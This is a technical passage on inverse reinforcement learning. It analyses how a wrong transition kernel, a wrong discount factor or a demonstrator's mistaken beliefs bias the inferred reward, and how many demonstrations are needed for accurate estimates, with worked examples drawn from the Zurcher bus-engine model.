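Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's policy π exactly but assumes a kernel P̂ instead of the true kernel P. For any function v of the state, the reward that explains π is α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Computing the average with P gives r, and computing it with P̂ gives r̂. Everything else cancels when we subtract:

r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = γ Σ ( P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) ) v(s′)

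Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so adding a constant to v leaves the sum unchanged. We can therefore centre v on zero, so that no value exceeds half its range, the gap between the largest and smallest values. Then

|r̂(s,a) − r(s,a)| ≤ (γ/2) × L1 error × range of v

For γ = 0.9 and an L1 error of 0.1 in the kernel, the error in the inferred reward is at most 0.45 if v has a range of 10, and at most 45 if v has a range of 1,000. The inferred reward is Lipschitz in the kernel for any fixed v, but no single constant works for every v, and the policy does not restrict v.

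*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar bound for several agents acting together. It contains the sum of γ|v(s′)(P − P̂)| over next states, plus a term for actions that the observer wrongly believes the demonstrators take. Because the bound uses the size of v instead of its range, adding a constant to v makes it looser without changing the error.

In the bus example, a new engine wears out with probability 0.5 if Zurcher keeps it. Suppose the observer believes the probability is 0.4, which is an L1 error of 0.2. Under reward A, the true soft values are −5.04 for a new engine and −6.35 for a worn one. Using these values, the observer would infer a reward of −0.12 for keeping a new engine instead of the true 0, but would infer the other three rewards correctly.

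But values of 0 for a new engine and 100 for a worn one fit the record just as well, and so do values of 0 and −100. Under the assumed kernel, both resulting rewards reproduce Zurcher's behaviour exactly, including his replacement of 31% of worn engines. Under the true kernel, the reward built from 0 and 100 predicts that he replaces more than 99% of them, and the one built from 0 and −100 predicts that he almost never replaces them.

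### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small error in the kernel has little effect on the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. They consider a hard-optimal demonstrator with a horizon of H steps, and rewards that lie between −1 and 1 and may differ from step to step. They compare the feasible sets for two kernels using the Hausdorff distance. If this distance is d, every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most d (or arbitrarily little more) at any state, action and step.

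When the observer knows the policy, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ is the largest product of the L1 error and the number of steps remaining. With ten steps and an L1 error of 0.01, ρ is 0.1 and the sets are at most 0.18 apart. (If the observer also estimates the policy, the only errors that matter are about which actions the demonstrator ever takes, because a hard-optimal demonstrator can mix tied actions in any proportion.)

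A feasible reward for an action equals V(s) minus the expected next value, minus a non-negative amount if the demonstrator avoids that action. The proof keeps the values and these amounts fixed and switches the kernel, which changes the reward by the error term derived above. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value can exceed the number of steps remaining, so the error is bounded.

The new reward may still fall outside the permitted interval. In a ten-step example by Metelli and colleagues, swapping the probabilities of two next states changes a reward of 0 to −9. They therefore divide the whole reward by 1 + ε, where ε is the largest change in the reward. This brings the reward back between −1 and 1 and leaves the hard-optimal policy unchanged. Division would alter a softmax policy, so for a softmax demonstrator one can skip it and let the inferred reward exceed its limits by up to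 ε.

Skalse and Abate reach the opposite conclusion in their 2024 paper on sensitivity. They prove that if two kernels differ at all, a model that assumes one is not ε-robust to a demonstrator who follows the other, for any ε below 0.5 in STARC distance. The theorem covers hard-optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal demonstrators. A year earlier, they had presumed that a nearly correct kernel would lead to a nearly correct ranking of policies, and had left the question for further work.

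Their proof uses rewards that can depend on the next state. For example, suppose keeping a new engine earns 3 if it wears out and −2 if it doesn't, and everything else earns 0. At the assumed wear probability of 0.4, the average reward for keeping a new engine is 0, so this reward and its negative both predict that Zurcher keeps or replaces the engine with equal probability. An observer who saw him choose this way could infer either reward. At the true probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 for the reward and −0.5 for its negative, so the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

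The problem remains if we measure STARC distance with the assumed kernel. Suppose keeping a new engine earns 1 if it wears out and −1 if it doesn't. In the true environment, a demonstrator with this reward and one with its negative both choose each action with equal probability, so the observer infers the same reward for both. But at the assumed wear probability of 0.4, the two rewards average −0.2 and 0.2 and are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

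Skalse and Abate also give an example on a grid where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Two reward functions can both give this action an average reward of 1 there, but give it rewards of opposite sign on a grid where the agent always moves as intended.

Their proof does not apply directly to a reward r(s,a) that ignores the next state, but potential shaping has the same effect. A shaping term computed with the assumed kernel does not generally cancel under the true one, which is why the fits with values of 100 and −100 made such different predictions. It does cancel if every shaping term under one kernel is also a shaping term under the other, for instance when actions do not influence the next state.

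Both theorems are correct, but they concern different kinds of closeness. Metelli and colleagues show that each feasible reward has some close counterpart after the kernel changes, but not that the observer will choose it. Skalse and Abate require every reward that the observer might infer to be close to the truth. Even with no kernel error, when the two feasible sets are identical and the distance between them is zero, the set contains the zero reward and rewards that rank policies very differently.

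The distances also differ, since Metelli and colleagues compare the values of r(s,a) directly, while STARC compares rankings of policies and ignores scale. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 rules out values in the hundreds but not Skalse and Abate's pairs, because shrinking a reward and its negative by the same factor leaves their STARC distance at 1.

For a softmax demonstrator, an upper limit on the range of v and a lower limit on the strength of the preferences are enough for a guarantee. Remove from the inferred reward the shaping term that v generates under the true kernel. What remains is α log π plus the kernel error, while the true reward reduces in the same way to α log π alone. The STARC distance under the true kernel is therefore at most

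length of the kernel error / length of the smallest version of the true reward

The smallest version of reward A has length 1.81. If the observer uses the true values, the kernel error has length 0.12 and the STARC distance is at most 0.07. If the values are 100 apart, the kernel error has length 9, so the bound is uninformative.

### When the reward depends only on the state

Some restrictions on the reward make inference far more sensitive to the kernel, even though restricting the reward is the obvious way to limit v. Suppose a demonstrator chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to state 1 or state 0. The first action reaches state 1 with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.45. The temperature is 1, γ is 0.9, and the demonstrator takes the first action 71% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.9.

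If the reward depends only on the state, the log-odds equal γ times the difference in probability times V(1) − V(0), so

V(1) − V(0) = 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.10) = 10

Let the demonstrator stay for ever in whichever state they reach, with the same number of actions available in each. Then a value gap of 10 means that state 1 pays 1 more per period than state 0. An observer who assumes a different effect of the actions infers a different gap:

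| Assumed probabilities of reaching state 1 | Difference | L1 error | Inferred value gap | Inferred reward gap per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 (true) | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.475 and 0.525 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −20 | −2 |

As the assumed difference falls towards zero, the inferred gap grows without limit. At zero, no state-only reward fits. If the difference changes sign, the observer concludes that the demonstrator prefers the state they are trying to avoid.

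If the reward could also depend on the action, the observer in the last row could keep the value gap at 10 and infer that the first action's reward is 1.35 higher than the second's. That inference is wrong, but it is within the limit for a fixed v, which allows an error of 0.675 for each action. When the reward depends only on the state, the mistake about the kernel has to appear as an error in the values, because there are no action rewards to absorb it.

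With more states, there may be no state-only reward that fits the observed behavior under the wrong kernel. The observer would then know that something is wrong, but not whether it is the kernel or the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

Metelli and colleagues give a counterexample for hard-optimal demonstrators in which an arbitrarily small error in the transition kernel causes a large error in the reward. One action reaches a state s₊ with probability ½ + δ and another with probability ½; otherwise the demonstrator ends up in s₋. The demonstrator takes the first action, so s₊ must be at least as good as s₋. If the observer believes the first probability is ½ − δ, they conclude that s₋ is at least as good as s₊. When the true rewards are 1 for s₊ and −1 for s₋, the closest reward that the observer can accept gives both states 0, an error of 1 however small δ is.

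They find the same failure for rewards that can't change over time. In a two-step problem, a demonstrator in a good state can choose action A, with reward 1, or action B, with a reward just under 1 and a slightly better chance of staying in the good state. The bad state has reward ½. The demonstrator chooses B in the first step and A in the last. An observer who thinks B makes staying slightly less likely than A does can explain the first choice only by making the bad state's reward at least as high as A's. The closest such reward function sets both to ¾, an error of ¼, which again doesn't depend on the size of the kernel error. If rewards could change between steps, a small adjustment to the first step's rewards would be enough to explain the choice.

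Their remaining counterexample requires the value of the demonstrator's action to exceed that of every alternative by a set margin. The chosen action has an immediate reward of 1, while the alternative has −1. The chosen action also has a probability of ½ + δ, instead of ½, of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the problem. Otherwise, the reward is −1 per step. With δ = 0.01 and 101 steps, the chosen action's value is higher by 4, with 2 from the immediate reward and 2 from future rewards. If the observer requires a margin of 4 but believes both probabilities are ½, future rewards add nothing to the difference between the actions. Immediate rewards between −1 and 1 can create a margin of at most 2, so no reward function is feasible. Holding the action values fixed would preserve the margin but push a reward above 1, and scaling the rewards down to fit the limit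 would shrink the margin.

Metelli and colleagues leave open which restrictions preserve the Lipschitz property. Some do. Take the earlier bus model whose only costs are m for running a worn engine and c for replacing any engine. If the observer assumes that a new engine wears out with probability w, Zurcher's behaviour gives

m = 0.41 + 1.18w

c = 2.41 + 1.18w

With the true probability of 0.5, the observer infers costs of 1 and 3; with 0.4, they infer 0.88 and 2.88. The error stays small because replacing an engine always leads to a new one, whatever w is. The cost of replacement is the same in both states, so the log ratio of the two replacement probabilities fixes the difference in value between a new and a worn engine at 1.31. In the state-only example, the observer has to infer this difference from the transition probabilities they have got wrong.

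### A wrong discount factor

An observer who assumes a discount factor γ̂ instead of the true γ, and holds v fixed, misestimates each reward by (γ − γ̂)E[v(s′)]. Apart from a constant added to every reward, this error is at most |γ − γ̂| times half the range of v. If the observer assumes 0.91 when the true discount factor is 0.9, the error is at most 0.05 for a range of 10 and 5 for a range of 1,000.

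As with the kernel, Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, provided that actions affect the next state somewhere. In their example, a traveller can go straight to a destination or pass through an intermediate stop. If the reward for going to the stop rises by 0.9x and the reward for leaving it falls by x, the two changes cancel under a discount factor of 0.9, so behaviour gives no information about x. Under a discount factor of 0.91, they reduce the value of the detour by 0.01x, so a large positive x makes the direct route better and a large negative x makes the detour better.

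Restricting the reward can help. Skalse and Abate point out that if only a single transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. In the state-only example above, a wrong discount factor can't reverse the sign of the inferred reward gap, but it can distort its size. An observer who knows the kernel but assumes γ = 0.95 infers a value gap of 9.5, close to the true 10. The reward gap per period is 1 − γ times the value gap, so the observer infers 0.47 instead of 1.

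### Acting in a different environment

Viano and colleagues ask how well a learner performs after watching an expert in a different environment, instead of how accurately the learner recovers the reward. The expert is hard-optimal and the reward depends only on the state. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state, and finds the maximum-entropy policy that produces the same frequencies in the learner's own environment. Let R be the largest absolute reward. Compared with learning from an expert in the learner's environment, the learner loses at most

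γR/(1−γ)² × L1 error

This bound contains no arbitrary v because the reward depends only on the state. The learner matches the expert's state frequencies, so it earns exactly the same total reward. The loss is therefore the difference between the best totals achievable in the two environments, and the best total is Lipschitz in the kernel.

The constant is still large, at 90 for γ = 0.9 and R = 1. If a learner trains in a simulator of the expert's environment, the bound guarantees a loss under 1 only if the simulator's L1 error is below 0.011. For comparison, all possible discounted returns lie between −10 and 10. Viano and colleagues mention methods that estimate the expert's kernel from the demonstrations before inferring a reward. Such estimates are never exact, but the bound limits the loss that the remaining mismatch can cause.

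An example by Viano and colleagues shows where the loss comes from. The expert tries to reach a state with a reward of 1 per period for ever, but 10% of attempts end in a state with a reward of −1 per period for ever. The learner's attempts always succeed, so to match the expert's frequencies it has to choose the bad state deliberately 10% of the time. At γ = 0.9 its return is 7.2, whereas always choosing the good state would give 9. Viano and colleagues describe their bound as tight, and the loss here is indeed proportional to the L1 error, but at 1.8 it is only a tenth of the bound, which is 18.

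If the expert succeeded only 40% of the time, the learner would have to choose the bad state more often than the good one. The inferred reward would then favour the bad state, the same reversal as in the state-only example.

When the expert's environment is more reliable than the learner's, there may be no policy that matches the expert's frequencies. For example, the learner can't match them if the expert always succeeds and the learner fails 10% of the time. Viano and colleagues state a rank condition for the existence of a matching policy, but it requires only that a set of linear equations have a solution. In this example the equations have a solution, but it gives the two actions "probabilities" of 1.11 and −0.11, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

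Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent. With probability κ, the opponent takes control for one step and chooses the worst available action. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the learner and the opponent together reproduce the expert's state frequencies. In the example with 10% failures, with κ set to 0.1, the opponent causes every visit to the bad state. The learner's own policy then always heads for the good state, and the loss disappears.

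This success depends on choosing κ well. The robust algorithm generally has a weaker guarantee than the standard method, with an extra 2κR/(1−γ)² of possible loss. Viano and colleagues recommend setting κ to about half the L1 distance between the learner's kernel and a rough estimate of the expert's.

They compared the two methods on four gridworlds with linear rewards and on a grid of coloured objects with a nonlinear reward. In every grid, a move either succeeded or, with a small probability, landed in a uniformly random square. This probability took five values from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and three values from 0 to 0.1 for the learner, and κ ranged from 0.05 to 0.2. As the expert's environment became noisier, the standard method got worse, while the robust one continued to perform well and often came close to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's environment had little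 noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main comparison used the best-performing κ, which a learner could not have identified without access to the true reward. When κ was too small, the robust method's performance fell steadily as the mismatch grew, much like the standard method's, whereas too large a κ reduced it only slightly.

Viano and colleagues avoid action rewards because the right action for reaching a goal depends on the kernel. In contrast to the state-only example, action rewards keep the inferred values stable by absorbing errors in the kernel, but those errors remain in the reward when it is used in a new environment.

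### Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs

The observer may know the true kernel and still use the wrong one, if the demonstrator is mistaken about it. A softmax demonstrator plans with the kernel they believe in, P_b, and their policy depends on the value function V_b that solves the soft Bellman equation for that kernel. The formula for a fixed v shows which reward an observer would infer by assuming that the demonstrator knows the true kernel P and using the same values:

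r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ ( P_b(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) V_b(s′)

Suppose Zurcher has reward A and thinks new engines wear out with probability 0.4, when the true probability is 0.5. He then behaves exactly like someone with correct beliefs whose reward for running a new engine is 0.13 higher. We can't tell the two apart from their behaviour in one environment, however much of it we observe. But telling Zurcher the true wear rate would change his decisions.

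Restricting the reward doesn't settle the question either. In the state-only example, a demonstrator who believes the actions differ by 0.05 and has a value gap of 20 makes the same choices as one who believes they differ by 0.10 and has a gap of 10. Some of Hong and colleagues' gridworld demonstrators held this sort of mistaken belief, because they underestimated how often they would slip. The reward error grew only gradually there, but the known range of the goal reward bounded the values.

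*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for demonstrators whose behaviour follows from a reward close to their true one. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does, up to estimation error. In a single environment, a demonstrator with a mistaken belief about the kernel fits this description if r′ is close to r and the observer's features can represent r′. With several environments, the proof requires one nearby reward to explain the behaviour in all of them. A fixed mistaken belief generally requires a different r′ for each kernel, because the correction to r depends on the gap between the believed and true kernels.

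The same problem arises when the observer learns from stated preferences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with observers who have an inexact kernel and cannot see the full state.

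## How many demonstrations are needed, with and without smoothness?

More demonstrations reduce the error that limited data causes in the inferred reward, at a rate that depends on smoothness, but they do not remove the error caused by assuming the wrong kernel. Suppose the observer knows the kernel, the discount factor and the temperature, and has n independent demonstrations.

### From curvature to a standard error

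Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the min-max loss with unlimited data, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it on the record. At θ* the model's feature totals equal the demonstrator's true averages, and at θ̂ they equal the averages in the record. The two sets of averages differ by a sampling error of order 1/√n. The estimate is therefore off by whatever change in θ moves the model's totals by that amount. Near θ*, a small change Δ moves them by HΔ, where H is the Hessian at θ*, so

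θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ × (sampling error in the feature totals)

By the central limit theorem, the sampling error is approximately normal with covariance Σ/n, where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across the demonstrator's trajectories. The estimate is then also approximately normal, with covariance H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/n. Smoothness justifies approximating the loss as quadratic near its minimum, and positive curvature makes H invertible.

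In the two-action example with γ = 0, Σ is p(1−p) and H is p(1−p)/α, so the standard error of θ̂ is α/√(np(1−p)). With θ = 1, α = 1 and n = 1,000 choices, the standard error is 0.071 and the 95% confidence interval is about θ̂ ± 0.14.

When there are several parameters, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error in the Hessian norm, whose square is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*). For large n, this squared error averages d*/n, where the effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣH⁻¹. The average excess loss, meaning how much higher the loss with unlimited data is at θ̂ than at θ*, is d*/(2n). If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and transitions are deterministic, Σ equals αH, so d* = αd, where d is the number of parameters.

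### What the Hessian norm hides

The observer's estimate of θ can be far off even when its error is small in the Hessian norm, as the table shows for θ = 1. The third column lists the number of choices, α²/(0.01p(1−p)), at which the formula gives a standard error of 0.1.

| Temperature α | Share of first actions | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 | Expected first actions among them | Squared error in Hessian norm after 1,000 choices (α/n) |
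|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 40,100 | 19,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 27% | 509 | 137 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 238 | 28 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 120 million | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

The last column improves all the way down. The number of choices needed falls as α decreases to about 0.42, where 228 choices are enough and the demonstrator takes the better action 92% of the time. Below that value of α, the number rises steeply because only the rare first actions show how strong the preference is.

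The figures for the two lowest temperatures are too optimistic. A normal approximation for a rare action requires dozens of examples of it, but at α = 0.1, a record of 22,000 choices contains the first action only once on average. There is a 37% chance that the action never appears, in which case the estimate is infinite unless the observer has set a limit on θ.

Low temperatures make the reward harder to estimate only because every decision compares the same two rewards. Suppose instead that the second action has reward θ − x, where x is a known penalty spread evenly between 0 and 1 across decisions, and the true θ is 0.5. Some decisions are then nearly tied at any temperature. With 1,000 choices, the standard error is 0.064 at α = 1, 0.010 at α = 0.1 and 0.007 at α = 0.05, so a more consistent demonstrator is easier to learn from in this case.

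### A guarantee for finite records

The normal approximation gives no indication of how large n has to be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, once n exceeds an explicit minimum, with probability at least 1 − δ

squared error in Hessian norm ≤ constant × ( d* log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²) )

Here B is the greatest possible length of the feature-total vector, and λ is the curvature of the loss at θ* in its flattest direction. As n grows, the second term soon becomes negligible, leaving the same 1/n as before.

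The theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps, a reward that is linear in bounded parameters, and bounded features. The curvature at θ* must be positive in every direction that behaviour can reveal. The demonstrator does not have to visit every state, whereas an earlier guarantee for reward parameters, by the same two researchers in 2024, assumed that the data covered all states.

The main difficulty in the proof is that θ̂ may lie some distance from θ*, where the loss could be much flatter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out with a bound of the kind that gave a minimum curvature earlier, on how fast the curvature can change relative to its own size. The third derivative of V is 1/α² times the average product of three cumulative feature advantages. If no cumulative feature advantage is longer than B_A, replacing one of the three factors by this limit gives

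|D³V[ξ,ξ,ζ]| ≤ (B_A/α) ‖ζ‖ D²V[ξ,ξ]

for any directions ξ and ζ. Statisticians call this property pseudo-self-concordance. It implies that moving θ by a distance of α/B_A changes the curvature in any direction by at most a factor of e. In the two-action example B_A is 1, so everywhere within α of θ* the curvature is at least 37% of its value at θ*.

Inside this region the earlier argument holds with inequalities instead of approximations. This is easier because the Hessian of the min-max loss does not depend on the record and so has no sampling error. The minimum sample size ensures that θ̂ falls inside the region. With the constants from the proof and 95% confidence, the minimum in the two-action example is 74/(p(1−p)) choices. For θ = 1 that is 376 at α = 1, 1.6 million at α = 0.1 and 36 billion at α = 0.05. When the first action is rare, a record of the minimum size contains about 74 first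 actions on average.

For 1,000 choices at α = 1, the theorem guarantees an error in θ below 0.46 with 95% probability, which is conservative compared with the 0.14 given by the normal approximation. A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size but uses the worst-case change in curvature over the whole parameter set. If |θ| can be as large as 5, its bound on the squared error at α = 1 is 40 times that of the first version.

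### Slow rates, fast rates and the lower bound

Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, such as that of Umar Syed and Robert Schapire in 2007, had shown only that the excess loss falls as 1/√n, with a factor that grows as the square of the number of steps. One inequality explains both rates:

excess loss ≤ (θ̂ − θ*) · (sampling error in the feature totals)

The sampling error is of order 1/√n. If we know only that θ̂ and θ* lie in a bounded set, the product of the sampling error and θ̂ − θ* is also of order 1/√n. With curvature, θ̂ − θ* is itself of order 1/√n, so the product is of order 1/n. Cutting the excess loss by a factor of 100 takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations at the 1/√n rate and 100 times as many at the 1/n rate.

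The fast rate applies to the loss and to the squared error in θ, so the error in θ itself falls as 1/√n, the ordinary rate for statistical estimates. This is still an improvement, because an excess loss of order 1/√n implies only that the error in θ falls as n^(−1/4).

No estimator's squared error can shrink faster than 1/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, for any neighbourhood of any θ and large enough n, every estimator has a squared Hessian-norm error of at least cαd/n with probability at least one half at some parameter in that neighbourhood. The proof places at least 8ᵈ candidate parameters in an ellipsoid whose radius shrinks as √(αd/n). The candidates are far enough apart that a sufficiently accurate estimator would identify which one generated the data, but their trajectory distributions are too similar for n demonstrations to identify it reliably. For a soft-optimal demonstrator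 and deterministic transitions, where d* = αd, the upper and lower bounds agree up to logarithmic factors and constants, though the constants are far apart because c is only about 1/7,000.

Despite these bounds, inferring a reward does not always require fewer demonstrations than copying the behaviour. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved in 2024 that behavioural cloning also has an error of order d/n, measured between trajectory distributions, when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d features. The comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy has the shorter description. Two costs may be enough to explain when Zurcher replaces an engine, while a table of his replacement probabilities for a hundred mileage brackets contains a hundred numbers. Cloning needs fewer demonstrations when the demonstrator follows a simple rule of thumb that no simple reward explains.

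### The price of luck

Random transitions add luck to the demonstrator's feature totals. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the effective dimension becomes

d* = αd + trace(Σ_luck H⁻¹)

where Σ_luck is the part of Σ that comes from the transitions. The extra term can be much larger than αd. Suppose that a decision pays θ if it succeeds, and that the first action succeeds with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. At θ = 0 and α = 1 the demonstrator chooses each action half the time. The feature is success, with variance 0.25, but the choice of action changes its probability by only 0.2, so the curvature is just 0.01. The effective dimension is 25, compared with αd = 1.

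An observer who minimises the min-max loss matches the success rate and needs 2,500 demonstrations for a standard error of 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate depends only on the choices, not on whether each attempt succeeded, so it needs 100 demonstrations for the same standard error.

In this example the likelihood is easy to maximise, but with random transitions it is not convex in general. There is also no finite-sample theorem for the parameter error of the maximum-likelihood estimate like the one for the min-max loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect such a theorem to be possible, but the Hessian of the likelihood depends on the recorded demonstrations, so a proof would also have to control the Hessian's sampling error.

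They do prove a bound for the maximum-likelihood policy. When the model is correct, the squared Hellinger distance between the demonstrator's trajectory distribution and the model's is at most of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every n, but it assumes that the observer has found the global maximum of the likelihood. If the model is wrong, the bound also includes the largest log-ratio between the two distributions, which may be infinite.

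### Flexible rewards and confidence intervals

Belomestny and colleagues drop the fixed list of features, and they learn from one long record of N decisions instead of separate demonstrations. Successive states in such a record depend on one another. If the process takes about τ steps to forget where it started, the N decisions are worth roughly N/τ independent ones. The observer first fits a policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then applies the least-squares selection described earlier. Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error, weighted as before by the demonstrator's behaviour, is at most of order

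α² ( Δ + Dτ/N )

D measures the size of the policy class, like a parameter count. Δ is the gap between the demonstrator's policy and the best policy in the class, plus any penalty on that policy. More data does not reduce Δ. In the two-action example, this weighted squared error is about α²/n on average, which is small at α = 0.05 even though the observer knows almost nothing about the size of θ.

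If the observer assumes only that Q varies smoothly with the state, the policy class has to grow with the number of demonstrations. When the state has k dimensions and Q has b derivatives, Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared error falls as N^(−2b/(2b+k)), again up to logarithmic factors. With b = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as much data for a one-dimensional state and 11 times as much for a ten-dimensional one. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a family of rewards that share a known shaping function. This kind of smoothness describes how Q varies across states, and the log-sum-exp does not provide it.

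These bounds contain unknown constants, so they do not give a usable confidence interval. Flexible methods such as neural networks make intervals hard to construct, because they usually converge more slowly than 1/√n and have biases that an ordinary standard error does not include. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* solves this problem for quantities that depend smoothly on the policy and the transition kernel, such as the difference in value between two policies.

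The method differentiates the quantity of interest and uses the derivative to remove most of the bias. In the two-action example at α = 1, suppose that a flexible method estimates p as p̃ = 0.70, while the demonstrator takes the second action in 73.1% of a large record. Putting p̃ into the formula for θ gives 0.847. The corrected estimate is

log(p̃/(1−p̃)) + (0.731 − p̃)/(p̃(1−p̃)) = 0.847 + 0.148 = 0.995

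which is very close to the true value of 1. The error that remains is roughly proportional to the square of the error in p̃. In longer problems it typically contains products of errors in two estimated functions. If each of those errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the product shrinks faster than 1/√n and no longer affects the confidence interval.

The estimates are asymptotically normal, and in large samples no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance. The theory requires every action's probability to stay above a fixed positive number. A demonstrator who takes an action twice in a billion decisions meets this condition, but no realistic record would be long enough for the confidence intervals to be accurate.

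### Estimation without a smooth loss

The econometrician Charles Manski's maximum score estimator, from 1975, does not assume the softmax formula. In the earlier example of decisions with a varying cost x, it assumes only that the demonstrator takes the better action more than half the time. It picks the θ that classifies the most choices correctly, counting the second action as correct whenever x is below θ. Unlike the softmax likelihood, it still converges to the true θ if the demonstrator's attention sometimes lapses, because the demonstrator still takes the better action more than half the time.

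The number of correct classifications is a step function of θ, which makes the estimator converge more slowly. Moving θ a distance e from the truth typically lowers the expected share of correct classifications by an amount of order e². The move changes the classification of a fraction of order e of the decisions, so the noise in the comparison is of order √(e/n). The observer can tell the two values apart only when e² exceeds √(e/n), which requires e to be at least of order n^(−1/3). With a smooth likelihood the noise is of order e/√n, which gives the usual n^(−1/2) rate. Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved the cube-root rate in *Cube Root Asymptotics* (1990) and showed that the limiting distribution is not normal.

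In *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model* (1992), Joel Horowitz replaced the steps in Manski's objective with a smooth curve. The curve becomes steeper as the sample grows, much as a softmax does when its temperature falls. Under his weakest smoothness conditions the error falls as n^(−2/5), and stronger conditions bring the rate close to n^(−1/2). Unlike Manski's estimator, Horowitz's is also approximately normally distributed in large samples. Reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data with Manski's estimator, about 316 times with Horowitz's at the n^(−2/5) rate, and 100 times with a correct softmax likelihood. The softmax likelihood needs less additional data because it assumes the shape of the demonstrator's randomness, which Manski and Horowitz leave open.

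Kinks cause a different problem when they occur in the quantity the observer wants to estimate. Suppose θ̂ is normal with mean θ and standard error σ, and the target is the hard-optimal value max(0,θ). At θ = 0, the estimate max(0,θ̂) is too high by about 0.4σ on average. More data reduces σ and the bias together, so the bias never becomes negligible compared with the standard error. Subtracting 0.4σ would remove the bias at θ = 0 but create one a few standard errors away. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter proved in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals* (2012) that no correction can remove the bias everywhere near such a kink, even approximately in large samples. The soft value function has no kink, so the bias correction in the previous section applies to it.

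Without noise, however, a non-smooth model can need fewer demonstrations than a smooth one. Suppose the demonstrator takes the second action exactly when x is below 0.5. Then θ must lie between the highest cost they accepted and the lowest cost they refused. After 1,000 decisions, the gap between these costs averages about 0.002, and it shrinks as 1/n.

### Learning the whole set of compatible rewards

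Metelli and colleagues estimate the feasible set for a hard-optimal expert instead of a single reward. To estimate the set to within a Hausdorff distance ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they prove that any algorithm needs, in the hardest problems, a number of samples of order

H³SA ( log(1/δ) + S ) / ε²

Here H is the number of steps (not the Hessian), S the number of states and A the number of actions. If the transition kernel is the same at every step, H² replaces H³.

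The formula mostly gives the number of samples needed to learn the kernel, since the main theorem assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy. By the Lipschitz theorem, estimating the set to accuracy ε requires an L1 error of about ε/H in the kernel. After m samples of one state-action pair, the L1 error is of order √((S + log(1/δ))/m), so each pair needs about H²(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. Multiplying by SAH, the number of state-action-step combinations, gives the formula. The S inside the brackets appears because the set contains rewards with many different value functions, and the estimated kernel has to be accurate for all of them.

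To prove the log(1/δ) part of the lower bound, Metelli and colleagues construct a problem with A actions. All but one lead to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the remaining action reaches the good state slightly more often. The learner has to find that action to work out which rewards would make the expert's own action optimal.

Uniform sampling, which samples every state, action and step equally often, matches the order of the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But with ten states, two actions, twelve steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 14,500 samples, while the guarantee for uniform sampling requires 3.6 billion.

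Neither figure is comparable with the number of demonstrations in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem. In that theorem, a demonstration is a complete trajectory, the demonstrator determines which states the observer sees, and the observer already knows the kernel. Here, the observer can query any state, action and step, and each sample consists of one random next state and one action by the expert. The two errors also differ, because a small Hausdorff distance does not identify the expert's reward.

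An observer who needs a single reward must therefore have a rule for choosing one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set, and estimate it from recorded demonstrations alone. Since a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, planning with this average gives the policy that performs best on average across those rewards. If every reward between −1 and 1 counts equally, some expert policies are more probable than others before the observer has seen any data, so Lazzati and Metelli define the boundary so that all expert policies are equally probable.

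When the expert's policy is unknown, Metelli and colleagues' method needs little extra data, because it only has to identify which actions the expert ever takes. If the expert takes each of those actions with probability at least 0.1, then 44 observations of a state are enough to see any particular one with 99% probability, regardless of ε. If the expert is deterministic, one observation per state and step reveals the whole policy. The jump that makes the hard-optimal policy non-smooth therefore also makes it quick to learn, but the demonstrations don't show how strongly the expert prefers the actions it takes.

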